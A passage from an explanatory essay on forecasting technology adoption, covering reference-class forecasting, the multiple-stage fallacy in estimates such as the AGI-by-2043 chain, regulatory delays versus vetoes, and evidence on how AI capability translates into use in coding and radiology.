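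This company is small, and small companies in the study waited longer for coverage than large ones, which lowers its chances. But a company that has already secured money and a factory probably has a better chance than the average device maker. The analyst might set the probability of demand at 0.4, which is still generous. The chance of reaching 500 hospitals within three years of approval is then 0.26, below the ceiling, and the chance of reaching them by the end of 2030 is 0.10.

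The base rate in this case covers only one condition, so the analyst can combine it with estimates for the others. The share of licensed American reactors that are running, two of 14, is a base rate for the whole outcome. That 14% already reflects the projects that ran out of money or customers, so multiplying it by a separate chance of raising money would count those failures twice.

### How far to trust the comparison

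The best evidence for reference-class forecasting comes from Britain, which made it mandatory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large transport projects that the government approved afterward. They cost 5% more than budgeted on average, compared with 38% for 50 public projects in an earlier government study. Britain had aimed for a 50% chance of finishing each project within budget, and 62% of the projects did so. The United States, which did not use the method, aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of 68 projects finished within budget.

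The two sets of British projects were not perfectly matched, and Park could include only completed projects, so the worst failures may be missing. The method corrected the average error, but individual projects were still hard to predict, with final costs ranging from 58% below budget to 176% above it. The implant's analyst can hope for little more than a similar correction to the average.

Other studies report more mixed results. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 papers and found a generally positive record with several exceptions. Iceland's road agency had little to gain from the method because its forecasts were already good. In a long case study of a Danish megaproject, the method did not improve the cost estimates. Applied to 57 dams financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some good projects as well as some bad ones. Most of this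 research concerns construction budgets, and forecasts of how quickly people will adopt a new product may be harder to correct.

The accuracy of the forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference class forecasting with two common alternatives. Cantarelli and colleagues report that it did better only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. But a narrower class contains fewer cases, which makes the estimate less precise. In the Medicare study, 28 of 64 devices (44%) eventually had coverage, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. If the analyst kept only the 16 devices most like the implant and found the same rate, the margin would double to 24 points.

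Finding comparable past projects is harder for new technologies, as Flyvbjerg acknowledges. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for instance, so there are no completed ones to use as a reference class. One paper in the review recommends comparing fusion plants with other projects that were equally new and complex. Forecasters can also keep a broad class and give the most similar cases more weight, but they then have to judge which cases are similar.

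That judgment leaves room for bias, because an enthusiast and a skeptic may choose different classes. The analyst can limit the problem by writing down two or three reasonable classes, such as all novel devices, devices from small companies and earlier heart implants, before looking up their rates. If the rates are close, the choice hardly matters. If one class gives 0.1 and another 0.5, the analyst should publish both, because a single figure would hide most of the uncertainty.

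## Avoid the opposite error of counting too many hurdles

The analyst gave the heart implant a 0.10 chance of reaching 500 hospitals by the end of 2030. A more cautious colleague might add six more conditions: surgeons learn the operation, purchasing committees agree, hospitals find operating time, patients consent, no rival releases a better implant, and the company avoids a recall. If each has a 0.9 chance, the estimate falls to 0.05, although the colleague has learned nothing new about the company. Most of these conditions were already part of "demand", so the colleague has counted them twice.

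### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, coined the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for splitting an event into many steps, giving each too low a chance, and multiplying them into a tiny number. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. When Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast, around March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination that summer.

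Yudkowsky thinks the most important mistake is failing to update on earlier successes. Winning the early primaries would show that Trump was a much stronger candidate than Silver thought in August, so Silver should have given him higher chances in the later stages. Even forecasters who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising victory changes their minds less than seeing one.

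Even if the market's 74% replaces the last two stages, Silver's forecast rises only from about 2% to about 5%, because the first four stages are still at 50% each. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, though, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting figure might not have been crazy.

Forecasters also forget that an outcome can happen in more than one way. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much for Trump, but it would have mattered for delivery drones. Someone who listed the FAA's general rule as a necessary step would have given Amazon little chance of reaching ten metropolitan areas by August 2026, but Amazon did it with individual waivers.

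The last part of the fallacy is a reluctance to use probabilities close to one. If each of ten steps has a 0.98 chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.82. A forecaster who never goes above 0.9 for any step will get at most 0.35, and one who never goes above 0.8 will get at most 0.11. Yudkowsky says people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially at risk, because they have learned to distrust numbers like 0.98. A skeptic who wants a low answer can also get one by adding more steps.

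A forecaster who estimates the chance of each step and multiplies can underestimate the chance that all of them will happen. This doesn't contradict Bar-Hillel's experiments, in which people overestimated the chance that a whole series of events would happen, because those people were judging the series as a whole.

### Is it a fallacy?

The multiplication itself is valid. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

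This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however closely the events are linked. The answer is wrong only if the forecaster uses the wrong numbers, or if the outcome doesn't need all three events. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the name doesn't distinguish these mistakes from merely splitting an event into stages.

Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of this error. Kaufman replied that he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had gone well. He had left out other routes to success because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

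A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. In a 2023 comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Kaufman cited that project and two other users of the method, and said that this still wasn't many. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had a count of how often such estimates turn out too low.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

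Kaufman was responding to the essay by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders whose list of self-driving forecasts appeared earlier. They set a high bar for "transformative AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which had to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They then estimated ten factors, each assuming success in the ones before it.

| Factor | Chance by 2043 | Running product |
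|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
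| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

Regulation has little to do with the low result. Assuming that regulators would never get in the way removes the 70% factor, which raises the answer only from 0.4% to about 0.6%. Removing all five derailment factors raises it to about 1.1%, while removing only the 16% for running costs raises it to 2.5%.

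Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. They admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they deny ignoring other routes, since their steps don't assume any particular kind of algorithm. They also say that their estimates for later steps take the success of earlier steps into account. Their 46% for chips and power assumes a world that already has very capable AI and is building factories and power plants far faster than today, and would otherwise be much lower. The same assumption raised their estimates of some risks, because they expected a world close to transformative AGI to have more regulation and more danger of war.

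### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* that its argument was "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning it required too many things to go right together. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and smarter AI for clumsier robots.

He compared the estimate to the sum of five random quantities, each equally likely to fall above or below its average. The sum has a 1 in 2 chance of being above average, because a high value for one quantity can offset a low value for another. Someone who requires all five to be above average will instead calculate a chance of 1 in 32.

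Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that this doesn't help, and in his example it doesn't. The chain rule gives exactly 1 in 32 for five independent quantities, but that is the probability of a different event. It is less clear how well the example fits AI. Sanders doubted that existing robots could do most human jobs, even with human-level AI controlling them. If he is right, better software could not fully substitute for better robots.

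Christiano also objected to the derailments, arguing that a war over Taiwan, where much of the world's chip production is concentrated, would make AGI harder to build but not impossible. Sanders said the essay already allowed for this, because its 70% was the chance that no war would delay AGI *beyond 2043*, and he thought most wars would not. Christiano then described the 70% as a consideration that lengthens the timeline, and thought it would make sense to list considerations that shorten it as well. He conceded that disruptions usually slow technology down.

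Leaving out favorable surprises can matter a lot when the starting figure is so low. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an unexpected event, such as an international race to build AGI, produces it by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date. The total rises from 0.4% to about 5.4%, and nearly all of it comes from a possibility outside the ten factors. One of the two authors agreed in the discussion that counting such events gives much higher numbers.

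### How the assumptions look in late 2026

The software assumptions now look too pessimistic. In 2023, Sanders called figures above 60% for the algorithms "completely reasonable". He and Christiano agreed that they differed most on how fast AI would improve itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company, which supports Christiano's view.

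The 40% for learning is harder to judge. Sanders supported it by noting that self-driving software was learning more slowly than human teenagers. Waymo has since made self-driving work, but its software needed far more practice than a teenager gets.

Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth can continue, the 46% for chips and power looks low.

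The 16% estimate for running costs was based on a comparison with the human brain, and assumed that computing had to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient. Christiano pointed out that AI could already match people at many visual tasks with millions of times less computing than such a comparison suggests. AI's progress since then at mathematics and programming supports his objection, though it is weaker evidence about the cost of physical work. Sanders said he could be persuaded to lower the computing requirement by a factor of 10 to 100, which would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points. If nothing else changed, the overall probability would still be below 1%.

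If a forecaster treats the first three factors as certain, the other seven still multiply to only about 10%. But the forecaster should revise those seven too. Sanders explained that he and Allyn-Feuer expected transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, to come near the end of the period, when even a short interruption could push it past the deadline. If the software is ready ten years early, a war has to cause a much longer delay to matter, so the 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war should rise.

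Regulation also matters more in absolute terms as the other factors rise. Deleting the 70% factor for regulation added less than 0.2 percentage points to the original answer, but it would add about 4.5 points to the 10%.

### Tell a delay from a veto

A *veto* is an obstacle that prevents the outcome, and a *delay* is one that only postpones it. Germany's nuclear phase-out was a veto for its reactors. Manufacturing problems delayed Fayuvi, Ultragenyx's gene therapy, by little more than a year. Whether a delay makes a forecast fail depends on the slack, the time between the planned date and the deadline.

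Suppose the drone company from the first section could suffer three setbacks: a dispute with the regulator, a shortage of motors and the loss of a major landlord. Each has an independent 30% chance of happening and would cause a year's delay. The deadline is the end of 2030.

| Tenth city planned for | Slack | Setbacks the plan can absorb | Chance of meeting the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2030 | 6 months | None | 0.34 |
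| Mid-2029 | 18 months | One | 0.78 |
| Mid-2028 | 30 months | Two | 0.97 |

A forecaster who treats all three setbacks as vetoes multiplies 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 and gets 0.34 for every plan. That figure is right only in the first row. When a plan has more slack, the forecaster should add up the possible delays and compare the total with the time available.

The same calculation should include lucky events that could save time. If the company in the first row also has a 30% chance of saving a year, perhaps by taking over another firm's launch sites, its chance of meeting the deadline rises from 0.34 to 0.48.

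A forecaster can decide how to treat an obstacle by asking how long it would delay the outcome in the worst plausible case. A regulator's rejection often causes only a delay, because the company can fix the fault and apply again. If the company runs out of money first, the rejection becomes final, so the same rejection may stop a small company but only delay a large one.

### Tell a required step from one of several routes

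A company needs the NRC to license its reactor design before selling electricity to the grid, but that step is optional for testing a reactor, even though it looks required. The test reactors of 2026 needed only the Energy Department's approval.

When there are several routes to approval, the forecaster should multiply the chances that each one fails, then subtract the result from 1. If the drone company has a 0.5 chance of getting a general permit in time and, independently, a 0.4 chance of getting enough individual waivers, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance that at least one works is 0.7. A forecaster who treated both as required would multiply 0.5 by 0.4 and get 0.2.

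Routes are seldom independent, though. A crash that turns the regulator against general permits would probably make waivers harder to get too, and the true figure would then be below 0.7. A forecaster should also be able to name the alternative route and who might take it, rather than assume that someone will find a way.

### Covid-19 vaccines: when authorization was nearly the last hurdle

The Covid-19 vaccines of December 2020 are probably the best-known case of rapid use after a regulator's decision. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December and gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December. The FDA authorized it on 11 December, and American hospitals started giving it on 14 December. Both countries relied on the same main trial, but Britain authorized the vaccine nine days earlier and started giving it six days earlier. This is good evidence that authorization was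 what held up the *start* of vaccination.

The FDA's decision could be the last hurdle because governments and companies had dealt with the others in advance. They normally wait for good trial results before spending heavily on production. In 2020, manufacturers made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and would have had to throw them away if the trials had failed. In July the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine if the FDA allowed its use, and patients would get the doses free. Payment and supply, which held up so many gene therapies, were therefore settled before the FDA decided. Officials had also planned how to deliver the vaccine to hospitals and store it at about −70°C.

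The United States also paid for more than one vaccine. Its program, Operation Warp Speed, backed six, and the FDA authorized two of them by the end of 2020. If each had had an independent 30% chance of being ready by then, the chance of at least one being ready would have been 88%. The real chances were linked, because all six trained the immune system to recognize the same viral protein. But the vaccines used different technologies, so one could have failed without the others failing too.

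Allyn-Feuer, whose essay is pessimistic about AGI, says he wrote in June 2020 that COVID-19 vaccines would probably prove highly effective and be in use at scale by late 2020. He was right about their effectiveness, and also about their use if "at scale" means millions of doses.

A stricter forecast failed even for the COVID-19 vaccines. American officials aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but the official count by then was about 2.8 million. Hospitals and health departments, already busy with the pandemic, needed time to organize appointments and staff. The country reached 20 million first doses in late January, less than a month late.

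Supply then limited vaccination until the spring of 2021, when doses became plentiful and the limit became the number of people willing to take them. President Biden wanted 70% of adults to have had at least one dose by 4 July. About 67% had, and the country reached 70% a month later. In Africa, the shortage lasted much longer because richer countries had bought most of the early supply, and fewer than one in ten people were fully vaccinated by the end of 2021. Regulators' decisions had much less effect where nobody had arranged the doses beforehand.

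### Checks that catch both errors

A forecaster can guard against counting too few or too many hurdles by estimating the outcome twice. The first estimate should be direct, from a base rate if there is one, and the forecaster should write it down before listing any steps. The second multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that their product was much lower than the figure they would otherwise have guessed, and they trusted the product. They may have had good reasons, but small errors grow quickly in a long chain. If each of ten estimates is 10% too low, the product is about a third of the correct figure, and if each is 10% too high, it is about 2.6 times the correct figure.

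When the two answers differ, the forecaster should look for the step that explains the difference. In the implant example, the product of the probabilities was too high because the analyst was too optimistic about demand. If the product is too low, the probability for a later step may not assume that the earlier steps succeeded, or two steps may describe the same obstacle.

A forecaster can also find the problem by merging steps. In the AGI estimate, the factors for running costs, robots and production multiply to 4.4%. A forecaster could ask directly, "If the algorithms exist and learn quickly, what is the chance that the hardware will be good and cheap enough?" Anyone who answers 30% doesn't believe all three separate figures, and should work out which to change.

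Writing two short histories, as if looking back from the deadline, also helps. In one, the regulator approved the product but hardly anyone uses it. In the other, the product is widely used. Writing the first tends to remind the forecaster of forgotten conditions. Writing the second may show that the product could succeed without one of the listed steps, or that a dreaded setback might delay it by only six months.

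Two estimates can also agree because they share a mistake. In April 2020, the usual benchmark for a fast vaccine was the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which had taken about four years, so a vaccine by December looked very unlikely. A forecaster who estimated the chance of finishing each stage of development in time, then multiplied those chances together, would also have gotten a very low number. Both estimates relied on the assumption that companies would finish one stage before paying for the next. A better forecast depended on noticing that governments were about to pay for several stages at once.

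## Separate what AI can do from how widely it is used

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put a single date on everything from better algorithms to robots cheap enough for most jobs. Many AI forecasts are vaguer than that. "AI will transform medicine by 2030" could refer to a test score, a product launch, doctors' habits or patients' health, and these can change years apart. A forecaster can avoid the confusion by splitting the forecast into four events:

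1. An AI system can do the task in tests.
2. A company releases it.
3. People use it widely in their ordinary work.
4. It changes how much people produce, or how many of them have jobs.

The table shows whose agreement the first three events need, for three kinds of product.

| | Coding assistant | AI that reads X-rays | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Nobody's | Nobody's, if the images are public | The state's, on public roads |
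| Release | Usually nobody's | The FDA's | The state's |
| Wide use | Employers' and programmers' | Hospitals' and insurers' | Passengers', and the regulator's again for each new area |

Nobody has to approve changes in output or jobs, but wide use of AI may not lead to them. A programmer can use an AI assistant every day and still finish the same number of programs.

Most software can be released without a government license, so the delays for drones and reactors are a poor guide to how fast a chatbot will spread. A company can copy a finished model onto thousands of computers within hours, whereas Amazon has to open a drone launch site for each new group of towns. Customers who dislike the software can stop using it the next day, but patients can't stop a gene therapy that way. Machines now make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Works in Progress'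 *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Meta owns both platforms, so it could automate the work without a permit or a customer's consent.

The older cases are better analogies when AI can injure someone or when a company has to build physical infrastructure. Self-driving cars are a use of AI, and other machines that move among people will probably also need years of safety evidence. Like gene therapy, medical AI requires insurers to pay for it and hospitals to change how they work. Nuclear power is a fair analogy for the data centers and power plants that AI needs, but not for the software.

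### Forecasts of what AI can do

Musk expected self-driving cars too early, but recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

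| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
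| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI's progress surprised people most in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

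Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise by a similar number of points each year, so that a model that went from 10% to 20% in one year would reach 30% the next. At low scores, steady progress usually means multiplying the score by a similar amount each year, which would give 40%.

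Adjusting these forecasts for the kind of delay seen in drone delivery would have made them worse. Bezos thought drone delivery was four or five years away, and Americans waited nine, so a cautious forecaster might double every estimate. In August 2025 Todd expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath in about 16 months. Doubling the wait moves the date to April 2028, but models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. The adjustment would have increased Todd's error from at least one year to more than two.

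Forecasts of use were also too low, but by less than forecasts of test results. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd's median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

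Bold public predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent ones, had graded five by August 2026, four of them as misses. A forecast about capability came true when an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two of the misses were about use, that AI would be writing 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But another miss was about capability, Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence can't establish a pattern, and they also fit Todd's finding that company leaders tend to predict advances too early.

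### More code, but few more releases

If regulators were the main reason that new technology spreads slowly, software should affect the economy soon after it becomes capable. The best evidence comes from programmers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

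The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What they counted | Multiple of the usual amount |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
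| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code and made 180% more commits, but released only 30% more software. Although no regulator has to approve the code, other people have to review the changes, combine them with the rest of the program and decide that it is ready before it can be released.

Demirer and colleagues describe this with an *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. They estimate 0.25 for AI's output and human effort, which is low. A simplified version of their model shows what that implies. Suppose that a finished program depends equally on the amount of code and the amount of human review, each measured relative to its starting level:

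output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 21% when AI doubles the code and by only 26% when AI supplies unlimited code. The equal weights are invented, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights. AI has to help with the reviewing too for output to pass that ceiling.

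The study also found that new apps appeared much faster on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, and somewhat faster on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a larger share of new apps attracted almost no users. Many of the additional apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

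Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some might have adopted one because they were about to start a busy period. To limit this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and checked that adopting ordinary coding tools had no similar effect. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is a larger gap. A bank that uses AI to rewrite its internal systems could benefit a great deal without releasing anything.

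### Radiology ten years after Hinton's forecast

Using AI to read medical scans requires a regulator's permission. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better than ..." (Wachter, *Premature Autopsy*). He said it would take ten years at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

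Hinton's statement combines a forecast about what AI could do with advice that only makes sense if jobs disappear. The forecast was at least partly right. In 2017 the model CheXNet detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and Knowable Magazine judged in 2026 that Hinton had been correct about AI matching or exceeding doctors' performance. Hinton has since said he was talking only about analyzing images.

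AI tools that read scans have not always performed as well in hospitals as in tests. Works in Progress reports that a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital where it was not developed, partly because hospitals use different equipment. Of the tools that reported their number of test sites in 2024, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. Most models also look for one condition in one type of scan, while a radiologist has to notice everything in the scan, including things nobody asked about.

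The FDA has been quick to authorize medical devices that use AI. It had authorized 1,524 by the end of March 2026, 1,164 of them (76%) for radiology, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. By September the total had passed 1,600, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

A 2016 prediction that radiologists would lose their work "once the FDA approves AI" seems badly wrong, but it would still be mostly untested if approval means permission to read ordinary scans without a doctor. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes an analysis of 1,430 devices, of which 1,376 came through the FDA's streamlined route for products similar to ones already on sale. Most radiology tools assist a doctor, who still has to read the scan and sign the report, and only a few may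 work without one. Treating these approvals as a test of the prediction is like treating the 2016 small-drone rule as approval of drone delivery.

IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of those few. The patient must be an adult who has never been diagnosed with such damage, and the software must reject any photograph that is too blurred or dark and refer the patient to a specialist.

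Independent AI would face other obstacles even with the FDA's full permission. Medicare and Medicaid, two US public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself, because one fault could harm many patients. The maker of IDx-DR got around this by agreeing to cover a clinic's losses from a wrong diagnosis if the clinic followed the instructions. A forecaster could look for similar promises from other companies, since a company that accepts liability is probably confident in its product.

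### Why radiologists are still in demand

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez. There were 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. An aging population and wider insurance coverage have increased the demand for scans, so these figures don't show that AI created any of the jobs. Without AI, hospitals might have wanted even more radiologists.

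Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than look at images, which took up 36% of their time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. They also supervised scans, taught, and talked with other doctors. A reader of Works in Progress objected that a typical radiologist spends a larger share of time on images, because the study counted meals as working time and many radiologists do no teaching or hands-on procedures.

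Even if radiologists do spend 36% of their time on images, AI could save a good deal of labor. If it halved that time, each radiologist could handle about 22% more work (1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22). If it eliminated that time, each could handle about 56% more (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56). But demand for scans can grow by as much. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Canadian hospital became 98% more productive at reading CT scans. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, partly because doctors order more scans when the results come back sooner.

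An older technology shows that wide use doesn't always bring the expected benefit. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and Medicare paid extra for its use from 2001 to 2018. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Someone who correctly forecast that approval would lead to wide use would probably have been wrong to expect that it would help patients. In a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Some doctors seem to have become less careful when the software marked nothing. In one trial, specialists who used it caught barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it caught 68%.

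Today's tools are much better, but few have had the kind of test that exposed the older software's flaws. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence that devices improve outcomes such as survival or hospital readmission. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had registered trials, and radiology had the lowest share, with trials for 0.3% of its tools (AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). Some of the untested tools may well save lives, but the FDA's list doesn't show which ones.

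The next ten years could differ from the last, because newer models can describe a whole scan. In November 2026 the FDA gave software that drafts complete reports its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sales (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). The rules for such products are still unsettled, and in August the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how it should assess medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that writes text. A radiologist who only checks drafts might get through far more scans, which would make Hinton's advice look more reasonable, though long after he gave it.

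### How long will the lag be?

People who study AI disagree about how much time to allow between AI becoming able to do something and that ability affecting the economy. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argued in a 2021 essay that slow deployment and regulation were reasons to expect AI's largest effects later than many people thought. Critics replied that when the technology is developed matters more. Barnett and his critics were partly talking about different events, widespread use and first development. An investor in hospital software needs to know when hospitals will buy it, but someone who fears losing control of a powerful AI is concerned with when it will exist.

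In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long the lag will last. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His "diffusion gap" is the time from then until AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs where they were useful, and he thinks AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

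Alexander's main argument for a short gap is that AI can organize its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s had to hire people to install them, secure them and train the staff. Alexander expects AGI to do all of this itself, starting the day after the company signs a contract. He also expects much better AI to arrive while ordinary AGI is still spreading, because his median estimate is four years from AGI to AI that clearly surpasses the top human geniuses.

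Alexander considers regulation a very strong argument on the other side, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years. But he points out that "even Waymo has only had a regulatory delay of about five years", and that some jobs need no government approval. He thinks success in those jobs will help AI win permission elsewhere. The five-year figure depends on what counts as a regulatory delay, since Waymo spent much of its nine-year wait in California gathering evidence that its cars were safe. It also leaves out the time Waymo took to expand afterwards.

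In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. Narayanan and Kapoor first set out this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years.

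Kapoor and colleagues think such obstacles can change. They want researchers to ask how regulators could speed up trials, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations, and they criticize people who oppose self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. On this view, a forecaster should estimate how quickly an institution might change, rather than assume that it will stay the same or that AI will make it irrelevant.

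The coding study offers some evidence on who is right. If better AI removes the human bottlenecks, newer tools should turn a larger share of their extra code into releases. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%, or about 2.5% more releases for every 10% more commits. For all three generations of tools together, the figure was 1.7%. Better tools produced more releases overall, but the stages after coding became more of a bottleneck. Part of the reason is that the agents that work alone cannot release software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Demirer told Eastwood that AI could ease many of the remaining bottlenecks.

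This supports Kapoor and colleagues for now, but it doesn't refute Alexander, whose argument is about AI that could also do the reviewing. Radiology raises a different problem for his argument, because insurers' exclusions and Medicare's payment rule would each keep a doctor in the job even if the FDA dropped its objections. Only the payment rule is a government decision, so a gap of more than ten years could come from private companies' caution as well as regulation.

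### Does real-world testing also limit capability?

Narayanan thinks that slow adoption can also hold back capability, though the dispute so far has assumed that developers achieve a capability before others adopt it. He and Cotra debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). An AI that books travel, for instance, has to learn to handle canceled flights and badly designed websites, and Narayanan argues that it will often have to learn this inside real organizations. That takes time, and customers may not want a system that still makes expensive mistakes.

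Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, suggested a way around the limit. Developers might train AI on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get and mistakes do no harm, and the skills might transfer to messier work. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view. Cotra then asked whether he would change his mind if a small team built an agent reliable enough to go shopping or plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said that would be "super convincing", but at the time he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could achieve it.

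AI's progress in mathematics since then doesn't settle the question, because a computer can check a proof without contact with customers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Radiology tools that do worse in unfamiliar hospitals also fit Narayanan's view. But many are small models trained for a single purpose, and Cotra's argument is about much more general systems.

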